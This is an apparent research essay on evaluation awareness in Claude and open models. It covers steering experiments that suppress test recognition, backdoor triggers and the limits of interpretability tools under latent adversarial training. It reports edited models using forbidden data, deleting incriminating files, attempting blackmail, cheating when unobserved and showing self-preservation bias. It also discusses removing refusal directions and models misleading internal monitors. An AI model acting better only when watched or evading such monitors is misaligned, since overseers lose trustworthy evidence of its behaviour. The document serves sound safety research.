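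Researchers call a model's recognition of a test "evaluation awareness", and they usually measure it by counting how often the model mentions a test in its written reasoning. That count can miss a lot. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) cites results from the UK government's AI Security Institute. When asked after an interaction, Claude Opus 4.6 identified 45.5 per cent of evaluations, compared with 12.5 per cent for Opus 4.5. But it raised the possibility of a test unprompted only 2.3 per cent of the time, compared with 11.0 per cent for Opus 4.5.

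### Fourteen directions in Claude Sonnet 4.5

Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card*, the safety report for a model released in autumn 2025, describes such an experiment. The researchers trained a sparse autoencoder on the model's middle layer and compared an early training snapshot with the final model. On scenarios that tempt a model to misbehave, the features whose activity had risen most included ones for fake or suspicious content, fictional content, machine-generated text, and writing about AI safety. The researchers added six related features, including one for living in a simulation or a dream. They derived four more directions from pairs of prompts, for example by subtracting the activation after "The following is a real scenario" from the activation after "The following is a fictional scenario".

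To inhibit a direction v, they subtracted a fixed amount of it at every token position:

h′ = h − αv

This method subtracts a fixed amount along v, whereas the ablation in ReFAT moves the activation to a chosen place. Suppose test prompts average 5 along v and ordinary prompts average 2. Subtracting 6 takes a typical test prompt to −1, below where ordinary prompts lie. Anthropic's researchers tuned α by hand to get the largest effect that left the model coherent, and discarded garbled transcripts.

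The table gives results for three sets of scenarios, in per cent. The rates after inhibition, in the fourth column, varied with the direction.

| Scenarios | Model mentions a test | Misaligned actions, no edit | Misaligned actions, direction inhibited | Older model (Sonnet 4), no edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temptations to act unethically (100 prompts) | over 80 | 0 | 0 to about 8–9 | about 11 |
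| Sabotage of research (50 prompts) | 100 | 0 | up to a few | over 40 |
| Financial crimes | 10 | 0 | 0 | – |

On the first set, inhibiting any of the 14 directions made the model mention tests less often, but only some of these edits led to misaligned actions. The sabotage result is weak. If two of 50 edited runs and none of 50 unedited runs went wrong, both failures would fall in the edited group by chance about a quarter of the time.

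An earlier snapshot of Sonnet 4.5 was more sensitive to the edits, some of which pushed its rate of misaligned actions above Sonnet 4's. Anthropic concluded that evaluation awareness probably accounted for some of the improvement during training, and that the model had also become better behaved for other reasons. Overall, it judged that Sonnet 4.5's good behaviour depends partly on recognising tests, but that even with the most effective edits the model behaved roughly as well as its predecessors or better.

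The researchers repeated the experiment in longer conversations, where another model plays the user and supplies the tools. Inhibiting the feature for fake or suspicious content had one of the largest effects. In one scenario, Sonnet 4.5 had to train a content filter and had access to real user data labelled "do not use". It normally left the data alone, but with the feature inhibited, it used the data and wrote that doing so violated the policy. In most of the new misbehaviour, the model complied with harmful instructions or went along with leading scenarios rather than pursuing a goal of its own.

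### Results for later Claude models

The system card for Claude Opus 4.6 reported modest increases in misaligned behaviour, mainly in cooperation with misuse and with harmful system prompts (the standing instructions that come before a conversation). In *Claude Opus 4.6*, the newsletter writer thezvi quotes two interpretations from the card. One is that the model might be more willing to help with misuse in deployment than in tests. The other is that the model might recognise misuse partly by asking whether a request is a test. In that case it would do the same in deployment, and the edit has removed a working safeguard. thezvi says it shouldn't be very hard to find out which is right.

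For Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic used three directions, each derived from automatically generated pairs of prompts. The pairs contrasted agents that do and don't recognise a test, outputs that are and aren't monitored, and agents that do and don't behave differently when observed. Anthropic subtracted each direction at every layer, scaled to a tenth of the average length of an activation in the middle layer. This was roughly the largest scale that didn't make the model produce strange outputs.

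Misaligned behaviour rose moderately, and the largest effect was again on cooperation with human misuse. Deception scores rose slightly, but no transcript scored above 4 out of 10. The edited model still did better than the unedited Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. The experiments used an early version of Mythos Preview, so the final model may differ. When Anthropic repeated the test on Claude Opus 4.7 with the same three directions, deception rose more than in earlier models.

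Later models have become better at recognising tests. Anthropic wrote in the June 2026 system card for Claude Sonnet 5 that the model's internal representations could largely distinguish evaluations from real use, though with only modest effects on behaviour so far. For Opus 4.8, Anthropic also relied on pilot use by its own staff and on sandboxes that it believed the model couldn't tell from real use, according to thezvi's *Claude Opus 4.8*.

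Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, two versions of one model released in November 2026, said they suspected a test more often than any other recent Claude model. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), Anthropic acknowledges that this makes their behaviour in real use harder to predict. In 43 per cent of audit transcripts, interpretability tools linked an internal sense of being tested to a concrete choice by the model, up from 36 per cent for Opus 5.5. But in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) complains that the system card contains almost nothing about whether the awareness made those choices better or worse, or by how much.

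An outside experiment suggests that the effect could be large. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) put Fable 5.2 in a programming environment where it could cheat, and it did so in 34 per cent of runs. Adding a line to the prompt that described the environment as part of a benchmark of agent behaviour reduced this to 7 per cent. The same line barely affected Fable 5.1 (57 to 53 per cent). peralice calls the work very tentative, and it covers only one environment. Fable 5.2 may have suspected a test even without the extra line, so it might cheat in more than 34 per cent of runs if it had no suspicion. Suppressing the suspicion with an activation edit might help to test this.

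### Models with a known answer

Nobody knows how often a Claude model would misbehave if it were sure that it was deployed, so the system-card experiments can't show whether the edited model misbehaves at that rate. Hua and colleagues (2025) therefore built a model whose deployed behaviour they knew. As Donnelly and colleagues describe it, training taught the model to write type hints (optional labels for the kind of value a variable holds) in Python code during evaluations and to leave them out in deployment. The model also learned to treat any interaction with a certain fictional company as an evaluation. An edit that makes the model act as though deployed should therefore stop it from writing type hints even when that company is present. Steering the activations towards deployment did reduce the type hints.

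This is encouraging, but an edit that merely disrupted the model might also make it drop a recently learned habit. The model also recognised an evaluation by a cue its developers planted, whereas an ordinary model has to infer from many small signs that it is being tested.

To address the second point, Donnelly and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-27B on about 164,000 synthetic documents describing a fictional family of models that print the section sign (§) whenever they believe they are being evaluated. Further training discouraged the model from discussing evaluations or the sign in its reasoning. The sign then served as a label for each prompt, and the model had to decide from the prompt itself whether to print it.

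They steered this model with a direction based on Hua and colleagues' contrasting prompts. They computed the direction on the original Qwen model, which had never learned what the sign meant, so the direction couldn't simply encode "print the sign". The table gives the percentage of answers containing the sign.

| Prompts | No intervention | Told "not an evaluation" | Steered towards deployment | Steered towards evaluation |
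|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 99.7 | 0.1 | 90.6 | 99.9 |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 99.9 | 0.5 | 79.1 | 100.0 |
| BBH (reasoning puzzles) | 63.2 | 0.9 | 37.9 | 62.6 |
| HarmBench (harmful requests) | 5.0 | 0.0 | 0.2 | 40.8 |
| WildChat (real users' messages) | 14.8 | 0.2 | 0.9 | 37.5 |

The last column is good evidence that the edit did more than damage the model, since damage alone would be unlikely to make it print an unusual symbol eight times as often on harmful requests. The direction must have some connection with evaluation.

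Steering towards deployment worked much less well. It nearly eliminated the sign where it was already uncommon, but on MMLU the model still printed it nine times out of ten. If a developer used an edit like this on a real model and saw no misbehaviour, the model might be safe, or it might still recognise the test despite the edit. A plain statement in the system prompt was far more effective, though a more suspicious model might not believe it. The wording of the statement also mattered. Telling the model that it was in deployment left the MMLU figure at 98.3 per cent, perhaps because a deployed model can still be under evaluation.

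Donnelly and colleagues found no reliable way to check the edit by reading the model's activations. They measured how well various methods predicted the sign, where a score of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Just before the model began to reason, the steering direction had a median score of 0.485 over four sets of prompts. The best method, which translates activations into likely words, scored 0.717. So a direction can change a behaviour without predicting whether the model was about to show it.

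The sign is also an imperfect label. It mostly appears when a prompt looks like an exam question, and it was slightly less likely to appear on prompts where the original model had remarked that someone might be testing its intentions than on other prompts. Anthropic's scenarios are mostly of the kind that drew such remarks, so the method could work better or worse on them than the table suggests.

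### Telling a hidden disposition from damage

Suppose that editing a model to suppress its evaluation awareness raises its rate of misaligned actions from 0 to 8 per cent. The model may have a misaligned disposition that it doesn't show during tests, or the edit may have impaired its judgement. A third possibility is that the edited direction represents something besides evaluation awareness, such as concern for ethics, which the edit removed as well. Anthropic considers all three explanations for Sonnet 4.5. In one transcript, the edited model did its routine tasks and then deleted files that would have incriminated it, without the reasoning aloud that usually precedes such an action. The researchers suggest that it may have slipped into taking every available action, or that the edit may have made it reason less well.

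Steering damages models often enough to be a concern. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (2026) lists less coherent text and loss of general ability among the side effects that earlier researchers have found.

The main control is to push the model just as hard in directions unrelated to tests. For Sonnet 4.5, the researchers used ten random sparse-autoencoder features, and none of them produced a misaligned action on the 100 temptation prompts. This makes it unlikely that a strong enough push causes misbehaviour regardless of its direction. How much more the control shows depends on how many of the 14 chosen directions had an effect. If only one of all 24 directions had caused misbehaviour, it would have been among the chosen 14 by chance 58 per cent of the time. If seven had, all seven would have been among the 14 only about 1 per cent of the time. This second figure assumes that the directions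 are unrelated, which these aren't.

*CounterSteer* (2026) ran into the same difficulty when using steering to make a model ignore malicious instructions hidden in the results of its tools. The chosen direction let 2.6 per cent of attacks through, compared with 19.1 per cent for a matched random control, but with only six random directions for comparison, the difference wasn't statistically significant. Two of the random directions also harmed the model's ordinary work more than the chosen one did, so an estimate of the expected damage based on a handful of controls may be badly wrong.

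It is also hard to match the controls to the real directions. Anthropic's random features had the same length as the chosen features, but the four directions from pairs of prompts varied in length. The edit that led to the deleted files used one of those four, so the random features aren't a fair comparison for it. For Mythos Preview, Anthropic built the controls the same way as the real directions, but from pairs of neutral sentences, such as a train arriving at a station and a train leaving it. However, a direction for trains may have little influence on a scenario about fraud, and would then do little damage at any length.

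A stricter control would use a direction for a concept that matters to the scenario but isn't about testing, such as urgency or formality, and would disturb the model's answers as much as the real direction does. *SteerCheck* (2026) studies what controls an experimenter needs before attributing an effect to a labelled direction. It makes comparisons at a fixed "functional budget" and measures how far a control built the same way but with random signs still points along the direction it is supposed to replace.

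No control of this kind rules out the third explanation, that the direction represents more than its label describes. Anthropic thinks this is less likely because neither the prompts nor the features' top examples mention good or bad behaviour. That is reasonable, but a feature's effects can correspond only loosely to its label. *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026) reports an experiment on the open model GPT-OSS-20B in which adding features for sycophancy raised evaluation awareness about as much as adding features for scheming did.

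Increasing a model's evaluation awareness can reveal an effect that suppressing it would miss. *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) followed Hua and colleagues' approach with an open 49-billion-parameter model. Suppressing evaluation awareness left the model's measured self-preservation bias nearly unchanged, but increasing awareness reduced the bias from 56.7 to 39.9 per cent. These results fit a model that behaves better when it recognises a test but usually doesn't recognise one. Words indicating awareness appeared in only 0.8 per cent of its unedited answers.

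Evidence from unedited models avoids the problem of damage. Anthropic's researchers took 1,000 responses from the earlier Sonnet 4.5 snapshot and looked at those that didn't mention a test. The activity of the four features that had risen in training predicted slightly better than chance which of these were misaligned. This supports a real link between the features and good behaviour, though evidently a weak one.

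Even if recognising a test does make a model behave better, the model needn't be deceiving anyone. Anthropic points out that recognising a test could simply remind a model of its ethical principles. For a developer deciding whether to release the model, this is about as worrying as a hidden disposition, because in both cases the model would behave worse in deployment. But if suppressing the model's suspicion damages the model, or removes part of how it spots misuse, then the edited model isn't a guide to how the original would behave in deployment.

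### Training against the edit

The experiments on Claude and on the models of Hua et al. and Donnelly et al. all use the edit to test the model. Turning the edit into latent adversarial training would be simple. The developer would subtract αv while the model reads a tempting scenario, and train the model towards the good response. If this worked, the model would behave well whether or not it represented the situation as a test. Making scenarios more realistic serves the same aim, but it can't guarantee that the model takes them for real.

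The training could also teach the model to ignore a feature it needs. The feature for fake or suspicious content presumably helps the model detect forged invoices as well as artificial scenarios. The model might also learn to detect the edit itself, since subtracting a fixed vector at every token leaves a regular trace that would be absent in deployment.

The developer would also lose a test. Good behaviour under the edit is informative now because training hasn't aimed for it. After such training, the model might behave well under that edit but still recognise tests by another route, just as Coalson and Hong's models learned to refuse without the original refusal direction. Donnelly and colleagues' model shows that a model can show less awareness of tests in its answers while still recognising them. Their training, designed to have this effect, halved the share of MMLU answers in which the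 model remarked on the test-like question, from 34.5 to 17.0 per cent, but the model still printed the sign on 99.7 per cent of the answers.

A developer could train against some directions and keep others for testing, but the two groups would have to be largely independent. Anthropic's 14 directions would be hard to divide this way because the researchers found some of the features by looking for ones that pointed the same way as the directions from pairs of prompts.

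## What an interpretable search space misses, and how training changes it

A developer can train against a direction, or hold it out for testing, only after somebody has found it. An interpretable adversary is therefore only as good as the tools used to describe the model, and the descriptions those tools produce must stay accurate as training changes the weights.

### Features that no text produces

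A sparse autoencoder learns a feature when doing so lowers its average reconstruction error. Suppose a model records some fact along a dedicated direction, with strength 40 on one token in a million. Leaving that direction out of the dictionary adds 40² = 1,600 to the squared error on that token, or 0.0016 per token on average. Leaving out an uninteresting feature with strength 2 on one token in a thousand adds 0.004 per token on average. An autoencoder with room for one more feature would lower its error more by learning the uninteresting one, though a larger dictionary could hold both. But if the direction never appears in the training text, leaving it out adds no error, so a larger dictionary won't help.

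The presence of the factors of RSA-2048 may well be such a direction, though this is inferred from how autoencoders learn, not shown by experiment. The adversary would have to build the missing direction out of others. If ten features again capture only about 3.5 per cent of its squared length, moving 40 units along it would take a perturbation about 214 units long, which caps based on ordinary text would probably forbid. A norm-ball adversary with a radius of 40 could make the move directly if its search found the direction.

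The feature adversary is more likely to succeed if the model represents the trigger as a combination of familiar things. Ordinary text mentions RSA-2048 and contains correct factorisations of small numbers, such as 15 = 3 × 5. If the model has a feature for each and misbehaves when both are active, the adversary can turn on both during a harmless prompt, even though no text has ever combined them. This would fit Christiano's argument that a competent failure must reuse machinery that also runs in training. But a developer can't easily tell whether a model would represent an event absent from its training data as a combination of existing features or along a new direction.

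### What dictionaries leave out of ordinary data

Dictionaries also miss things that their training data does contain. In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues on Google DeepMind's interpretability team published a test on the chat version of Gemma 2 9B. They compared how well different probes detected harmful intent in users' prompts. One was a linear probe on the whole activation, and the others could use only a few sparse-autoencoder features. The training set had 4,046 prompts, some disguised by jailbreaks. Another 3,850 prompts came from other datasets and included jailbreaks that were not in the training set. The researchers had thought that a probe with few features might do better on the unfamiliar prompts, because it would have fewer ways to pick up misleading clues.

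The ordinary linear probe was nearly perfect on both sets. A single feature couldn't fit the training prompts. About 20 features could, and they also did well on similar prompts, but did distinctly worse than the linear probe on unfamiliar ones. A linear probe that read the autoencoder's reconstruction instead of the original activation also did distinctly worse than the ordinary probe on unfamiliar prompts. The autoencoder evidently discarded relevant information, which would end up in the reconstruction error, where a feature adversary can't reach it.

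The original autoencoders were trained on general text, which included none of the model's own chat replies. Fine-tuning them on chats closed about half the gap to the linear probe. Adding the harmful prompts to the fine-tuning data made no significant difference, and neither did resetting some features to make room for new ones. Smith and colleagues leave open whether the autoencoder fails to learn a concept that the model has, or whether the model has no single concept of harmful intent and the linear probe combines many concepts.

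These experiments test whether features can detect harmful intent in prompts, but an adversary only needs to find a change in the features that makes the model fail. Twenty features that fit the known jailbreaks might be enough for it to imitate them. Still, poor results on unfamiliar jailbreaks are a bad sign for a method meant to prepare models for failures nobody foresaw.

In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) reached similar conclusions about probing. Autoencoder features sometimes outperformed standard methods on individual datasets, but adding them to a collection of those methods brought no consistent improvement. In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, the researchers say they were repeatedly encouraged by early results that disappeared once they found a strong baseline. They also warn that a lower reconstruction error may not make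 an autoencoder more useful, so a developer shouldn't choose an adversary's dictionary by that measure alone.

After its own results, DeepMind's team gave fundamental research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority. It planned to work instead on comparing models with each other, on models deliberately built to deceive, and on models that reason before answering. The team still expected autoencoders to help explore mysterious failures, and it pointed to Matryoshka autoencoders, a modified design that substantially reduced feature absorption, as a sign that some of their faults can be fixed.

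The better evidence for a feature adversary comes from experiments that edit features. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* cites one in which switching off features worked better than the baselines at stopping a model from writing regular expressions (compact codes for text patterns) when labelled data was scarce. Smith and colleagues reply that a concept this simple is probably easy for an autoencoder to capture. Concept ablation fine-tuning is a less artificial success, but the researchers knew which unwanted lesson they were trying to keep the model from learning.

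### Training away only what people can understand

Better transparency tools create another problem, which Christiano described in 2018. Whenever the tools reveal how a model might fail, developers can produce suitable data and train the failure away. After many rounds, they may have removed the failures that people can understand and left the rest. Christiano thought developers should train failures away like this only if they had great faith in their methods. If they had doubts and the tools revealed even one potential catastrophe, he thought they should treat it as a near miss and seriously rework the project.

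Latent adversarial training does what he warned about, many times per run. Suppose a switch adds 0.8 times an activation's first coordinate to 0.6 times its second, and causes bad behaviour if the total exceeds 3. The dictionary has a feature for the first coordinate but none for the second. Starting from an activation of (0, 0), the real trigger produces (8, 6). The feature adversary can raise the first coordinate to 8, and the norm-ball adversary can move the activation up to a distance of 10 in any direction. The table gives the total each can produce.

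| | Switch's multipliers | Feature adversary | Norm-ball adversary | Real trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.8 and 0.6 | 6.4 | 10 | 10 |
| After training against the feature | 0 and 0.6 | 0 | 6 | 3.6 |

Because the adversary never changes the second coordinate, training doesn't push the second multiplier to change. By the end, the feature adversary finds no failures, but the trigger still works. Training did reduce the trigger's effect by almost two thirds, and would have disabled a switch with a threshold of 5. But the dictionary can't describe the part of the switch that remains, so inspecting the model with the same dictionary wouldn't reveal it, although the norm-ball adversary would still find it.

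To avoid this, a tool would need to be what Hubinger calls "robust-to-training" in *A transparency and interpretability tech tree* (2022), meaning that it continues to give correct answers when developers train on its output. Suppose a tool reports that a model cares about gold coins, and developers train the model until the tool reports that it doesn't. If the tool is robust, the model has stopped caring about them, but if the tool is fragile, the model may still care in a way the tool no longer detects. Researchers have since found that models can learn activations that mislead monitors of their internals.

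A feature adversary puts less pressure on its dictionary than this, because the training loss depends on the model's answers, not on the dictionary's output. Training therefore doesn't directly reward the model for making a feature misleading. The switch shows that the outcome can still be similar, because training removes the model's response to the directions the adversary searches but leaves its response to others.

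Hubinger also distinguishes understanding part of a model from being able to say whether a property exists anywhere in it. Partial understanding is enough to make an adversary that searches a few hundred known features useful. To conclude from that adversary's failure that the model is safe, a developer would need the second ability, in a form that survives training. Hubinger writes that with this level of transparency, even if it worked only on models that aren't trying to evade it, he would start to believe that solving alignment was within reach. He mentions relaxed adversarial training as the kind of method it would allow. In 2022 he considered progress even on the easier goal, partial transparency that survives training, "essentially nonexistent".

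He expects models that deliberately evade inspection to be harder still. Gradient descent takes small local steps that researchers might learn to follow, whereas a deceptive model could adopt a simple policy such as behaving well until something very strange happens. He acknowledges the counterargument that gradient descent has more direct access to the model's internals and usually far more computation.

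He suggests getting around this difficulty by looking for something that deception requires, such as planning far ahead, before the deception itself develops. A feature adversary could similarly strengthen planning features instead of searching for an unknown trigger. That would help with missing features, but only if the model has no other way to produce the same behaviour.

### Refusal after latent adversarial training

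A dictionary or probe that describes a model well before training may not describe it well afterwards. In *Latent Adversarial Training Improves the Representation of Refusal*, Abbas, Petrova and colleagues (2025) measured how much one direction changes by comparing Llama-2-7B-chat with two versions that had been trained further, one against perturbed word embeddings and one against norm-limited perturbations of the residual stream at the fourth layer.

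For each model, they took 100 pairs of harmful and harmless requests and recorded the difference between the two activations at layer 14. They then used singular value decomposition to find the perpendicular directions that account for most of the variation in these differences. The first two directions accounted for about 74 per cent of the variation after latent adversarial training, compared with about 54 per cent in the original model and 49 per cent after embedding training. Most of the increase was in the second direction, which rose from about 5 to 20 per cent. They had expected latent perturbations to spread refusal over more directions.

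They also removed a refusal direction from every layer and counted how often each model still refused 520 harmful requests. The table gives the refusal rates, in per cent, for directions computed from different models.

| Model under attack | Its own direction | Original model's direction | Direction from the latent-trained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 20.4 | 20.4 | 10.8 |
| Trained on perturbed embeddings | 38.1 | 24.0 | 13.7 |
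| Trained on latent perturbations | 16.9 | 25.8 | 16.9 |

An adversary that kept using the original direction would have made the latent-trained model look more robust than it was. The model still refused 25.8 per cent of requests under that direction, compared with 16.9 per cent under its own direction. With 520 requests, that gap is unlikely to be due to chance.

Abbas and colleagues conclude that latent adversarial training leaves a model more vulnerable to having its own refusal direction removed. The evidence is weaker here, because the difference from the original model is only 3.5 points (16.9 against 20.4) and could easily be chance. When the same direction is removed from all three models, the latent-trained one refuses most often. The training therefore seems to have produced a more effective direction for attackers to remove rather than a weaker model.

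An older direction can do more damage than a current one. Removing the embedding-trained model's own direction left it refusing 38.1 per cent of requests, while removing the original model's direction left it refusing only 24.0 per cent. An adversary that replaced the old direction with the recomputed one would therefore have become weaker. Keeping earlier directions and using whichever does the most damage would be safer, and resembles the growing list that Coalson and Hong trained against.

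These results come from one 7-billion-parameter model and an adversary limited only by size. An adversary confined to one direction might move the representation more, because all its pressure falls on that direction. If refusal also becomes concentrated in two directions in other models, a developer could start training with a norm ball and then switch to a small interpretable search space, which would capture more of refusal than it would have at the start. Nobody appears to have tried this, and the directions that account for most of the variation between requests may not account for most of the behaviour.

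### What it costs to keep up

Updating a single probe direction takes only a few dozen labelled requests, as in ReFAT, but those requests also determine what the adversary can find. If training moves refusal of some kinds of request to a new direction and the examples don't include those kinds, the update will miss the new direction.

Updating a dictionary takes much more work. The autoencoder needs a large sample of new activations, and the developer then has to recompute the limits on each feature's strength and check that the feature's name still fits. Smith and colleagues found that fine-tuning an existing autoencoder on chats worked about as well as training a new one on them, which suggests that an update doesn't require training a new autoencoder. But they were adapting the autoencoder to new text while the model stayed the same, and adapting it to a model whose weights keep changing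 may be harder.

A developer could instead leave the dictionary alone and look for signs that it has gone out of date, by running the frozen autoencoder on the same ordinary text throughout training and checking whether its reconstruction error rises. This takes little compute, but it wouldn't detect a change in how later layers use a feature. In the switch example, only the multipliers change, not the activations, so the reconstruction error would stay the same.

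Another option is to train with an extra loss that keeps the activations close to the original model's on ordinary prompts. Shah and colleagues used a loss of this kind to preserve normal behaviour. Such a loss would help keep the dictionary valid on those prompts, but it would rule out some repairs, since a model may need to represent things differently to become robust. It also doesn't ensure that activations stay close to the original model's on unfamiliar inputs.

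### Using words as directions

A newer technique avoids training a dictionary altogether. In July 2026, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic introduced the Jacobian lens in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. It gives every token in a model's vocabulary a direction at each layer, according to how strongly that direction would lead the model to produce the token, now or later in the text. For layer ℓ, the calculation is

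J = average of ∂h_final / ∂h_ℓ

where h_ℓ is an activation at one token position, h_final is the last layer's activation at the same or a later position, and the average runs over positions in 1,000 prompts. Multiplying J by the matrix that turns final activations into token scores gives one vector per token. The researchers call the set of activations made from non-negative amounts of a few such vectors, usually no more than 25, the J-space.

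The J-space part of an activation never accounted for more than 10 per cent of the variance, but it strongly influenced what models reported about their own thoughts. In one experiment, Claude Sonnet 4.5 thought of something in a category, such as a sport, and then named it. The researchers split the model's representation of each concept into its J-space part and the remainder, scaled both to the same size, and used each to substitute a different concept. The J-space part brought the new concept into the model's five most likely answers in 59 per cent of trials, compared with 5 per cent for the remainder. This is partly because of how they built the lens, which is designed to find directions that lead to speech. But suppressing the strongest J-space directions also cut accuracy to nearly zero on questions that need several silent steps of reasoning, while leaving multiple-choice tests of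 knowledge almost unaffected.

They also used the lens to study evaluation awareness. In a test scenario, Sonnet 4.5 learns from emails that an executive who plans to shut it down is having an affair. Removing the directions for 28 tokens such as "fake", "fictional" and "benchmark" reduced how often the model called the situation a test from 71 to 3 per cent. Attempts at blackmail rose from none in 180 runs to 13. It is again unclear whether the edit revealed a hidden disposition or damaged the model, although in most edited runs the model still refused and gave coherent ethical reasons.

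Another experiment suggests how an adversary might use the J-space. The researchers trained Claude Haiku 4.5 to write about ethical principles whenever someone interrupted a task and asked it to reflect. They then tested it, without interruptions, on 27 transcripts in which an agent had invented a software bug and had to report its progress. The training reduced the average dishonesty score, on a scale from 0 to 1, from 0.25 to 0.07. Removing the directions of 176 tokens related to ethics and reflection raised the score back to 0.22, while the same edit left the untrained model at 0.25. A developer could apply that edit during further training, as ReFAT does with the refusal direction, to teach the model to be honest without depending on those directions.

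That use is conjecture, as is any other use of the J-space to confine a training adversary. But the adversary could choose a few words and how strongly to add each one, and people could read those choices immediately. The directions would also keep their names when the model is updated, because the direction for "fake" is always the one that leads to the word "fake", whereas a retrained autoencoder may divide up the model's concepts differently. However, updating J directly would take one backward pass per prompt for each number in the residual stream, or about four million passes for 1,000 prompts and a stream of 4,096 numbers. Estimating it from random samples might take much less compute.

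Each direction in this search space is defined by what it makes the model output, so an adversary can produce the word "kill" by adding the direction for "kill", much as Jermyn's Surgeon could if it were free to edit the final layer. Earlier search spaces mostly avoided this problem. It is worst near the output, where Gurnee and colleagues find that the J-space mostly represents the next word. A developer would have to exclude those layers and forbid the words of the harmful answer, and perhaps their near-synonyms.

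Single words also describe a model's state only roughly. If "spider", "legs" and "eight" are all active, the lens doesn't show how the model relates them. No token means "the factors of RSA-2048 are here", and the combination of "RSA", "factors" and "solved" might represent a news story about the contest just as easily as the actual factors. The researchers have a version of the lens for phrases but think it needs improvement.

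Coverage probably depends most on whether the bad behaviour involves this kind of silent reasoning. Anthropic writes that the J-space plays no part in most of what a language model does, and Gurnee and colleagues caution that well-practised misbehaviour might bypass it. Two models that other researchers had trained to misbehave provide some encouraging evidence. In one, which had learned to cheat on coding tasks, words such as "fake" and "secretly" appeared in the J-space on ordinary coding requests, but not on other requests. In the other, which had a hidden aim of pleasing the system that scored its answers, "reward" and "bias" appeared even on unrelated questions. Neither result shows that removing or adding those words would control the misbehaviour. A backdoor trained until a fixed string directly triggers a fixed response seems the kind of failure most likely to leave no such words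 in the J-space.

Sparse autoencoders may help fill some of these gaps. Only a small fraction of their features lie close to the J-space, but in some layers the next layer amplified the closest ones even more than it amplified the word directions. Gurnee and colleagues take this as a sign that such features may describe the model's workspace better than single words can. An adversary could use the lens to choose these features from a large dictionary, which would narrow its search without limiting it to concepts with one-word names.
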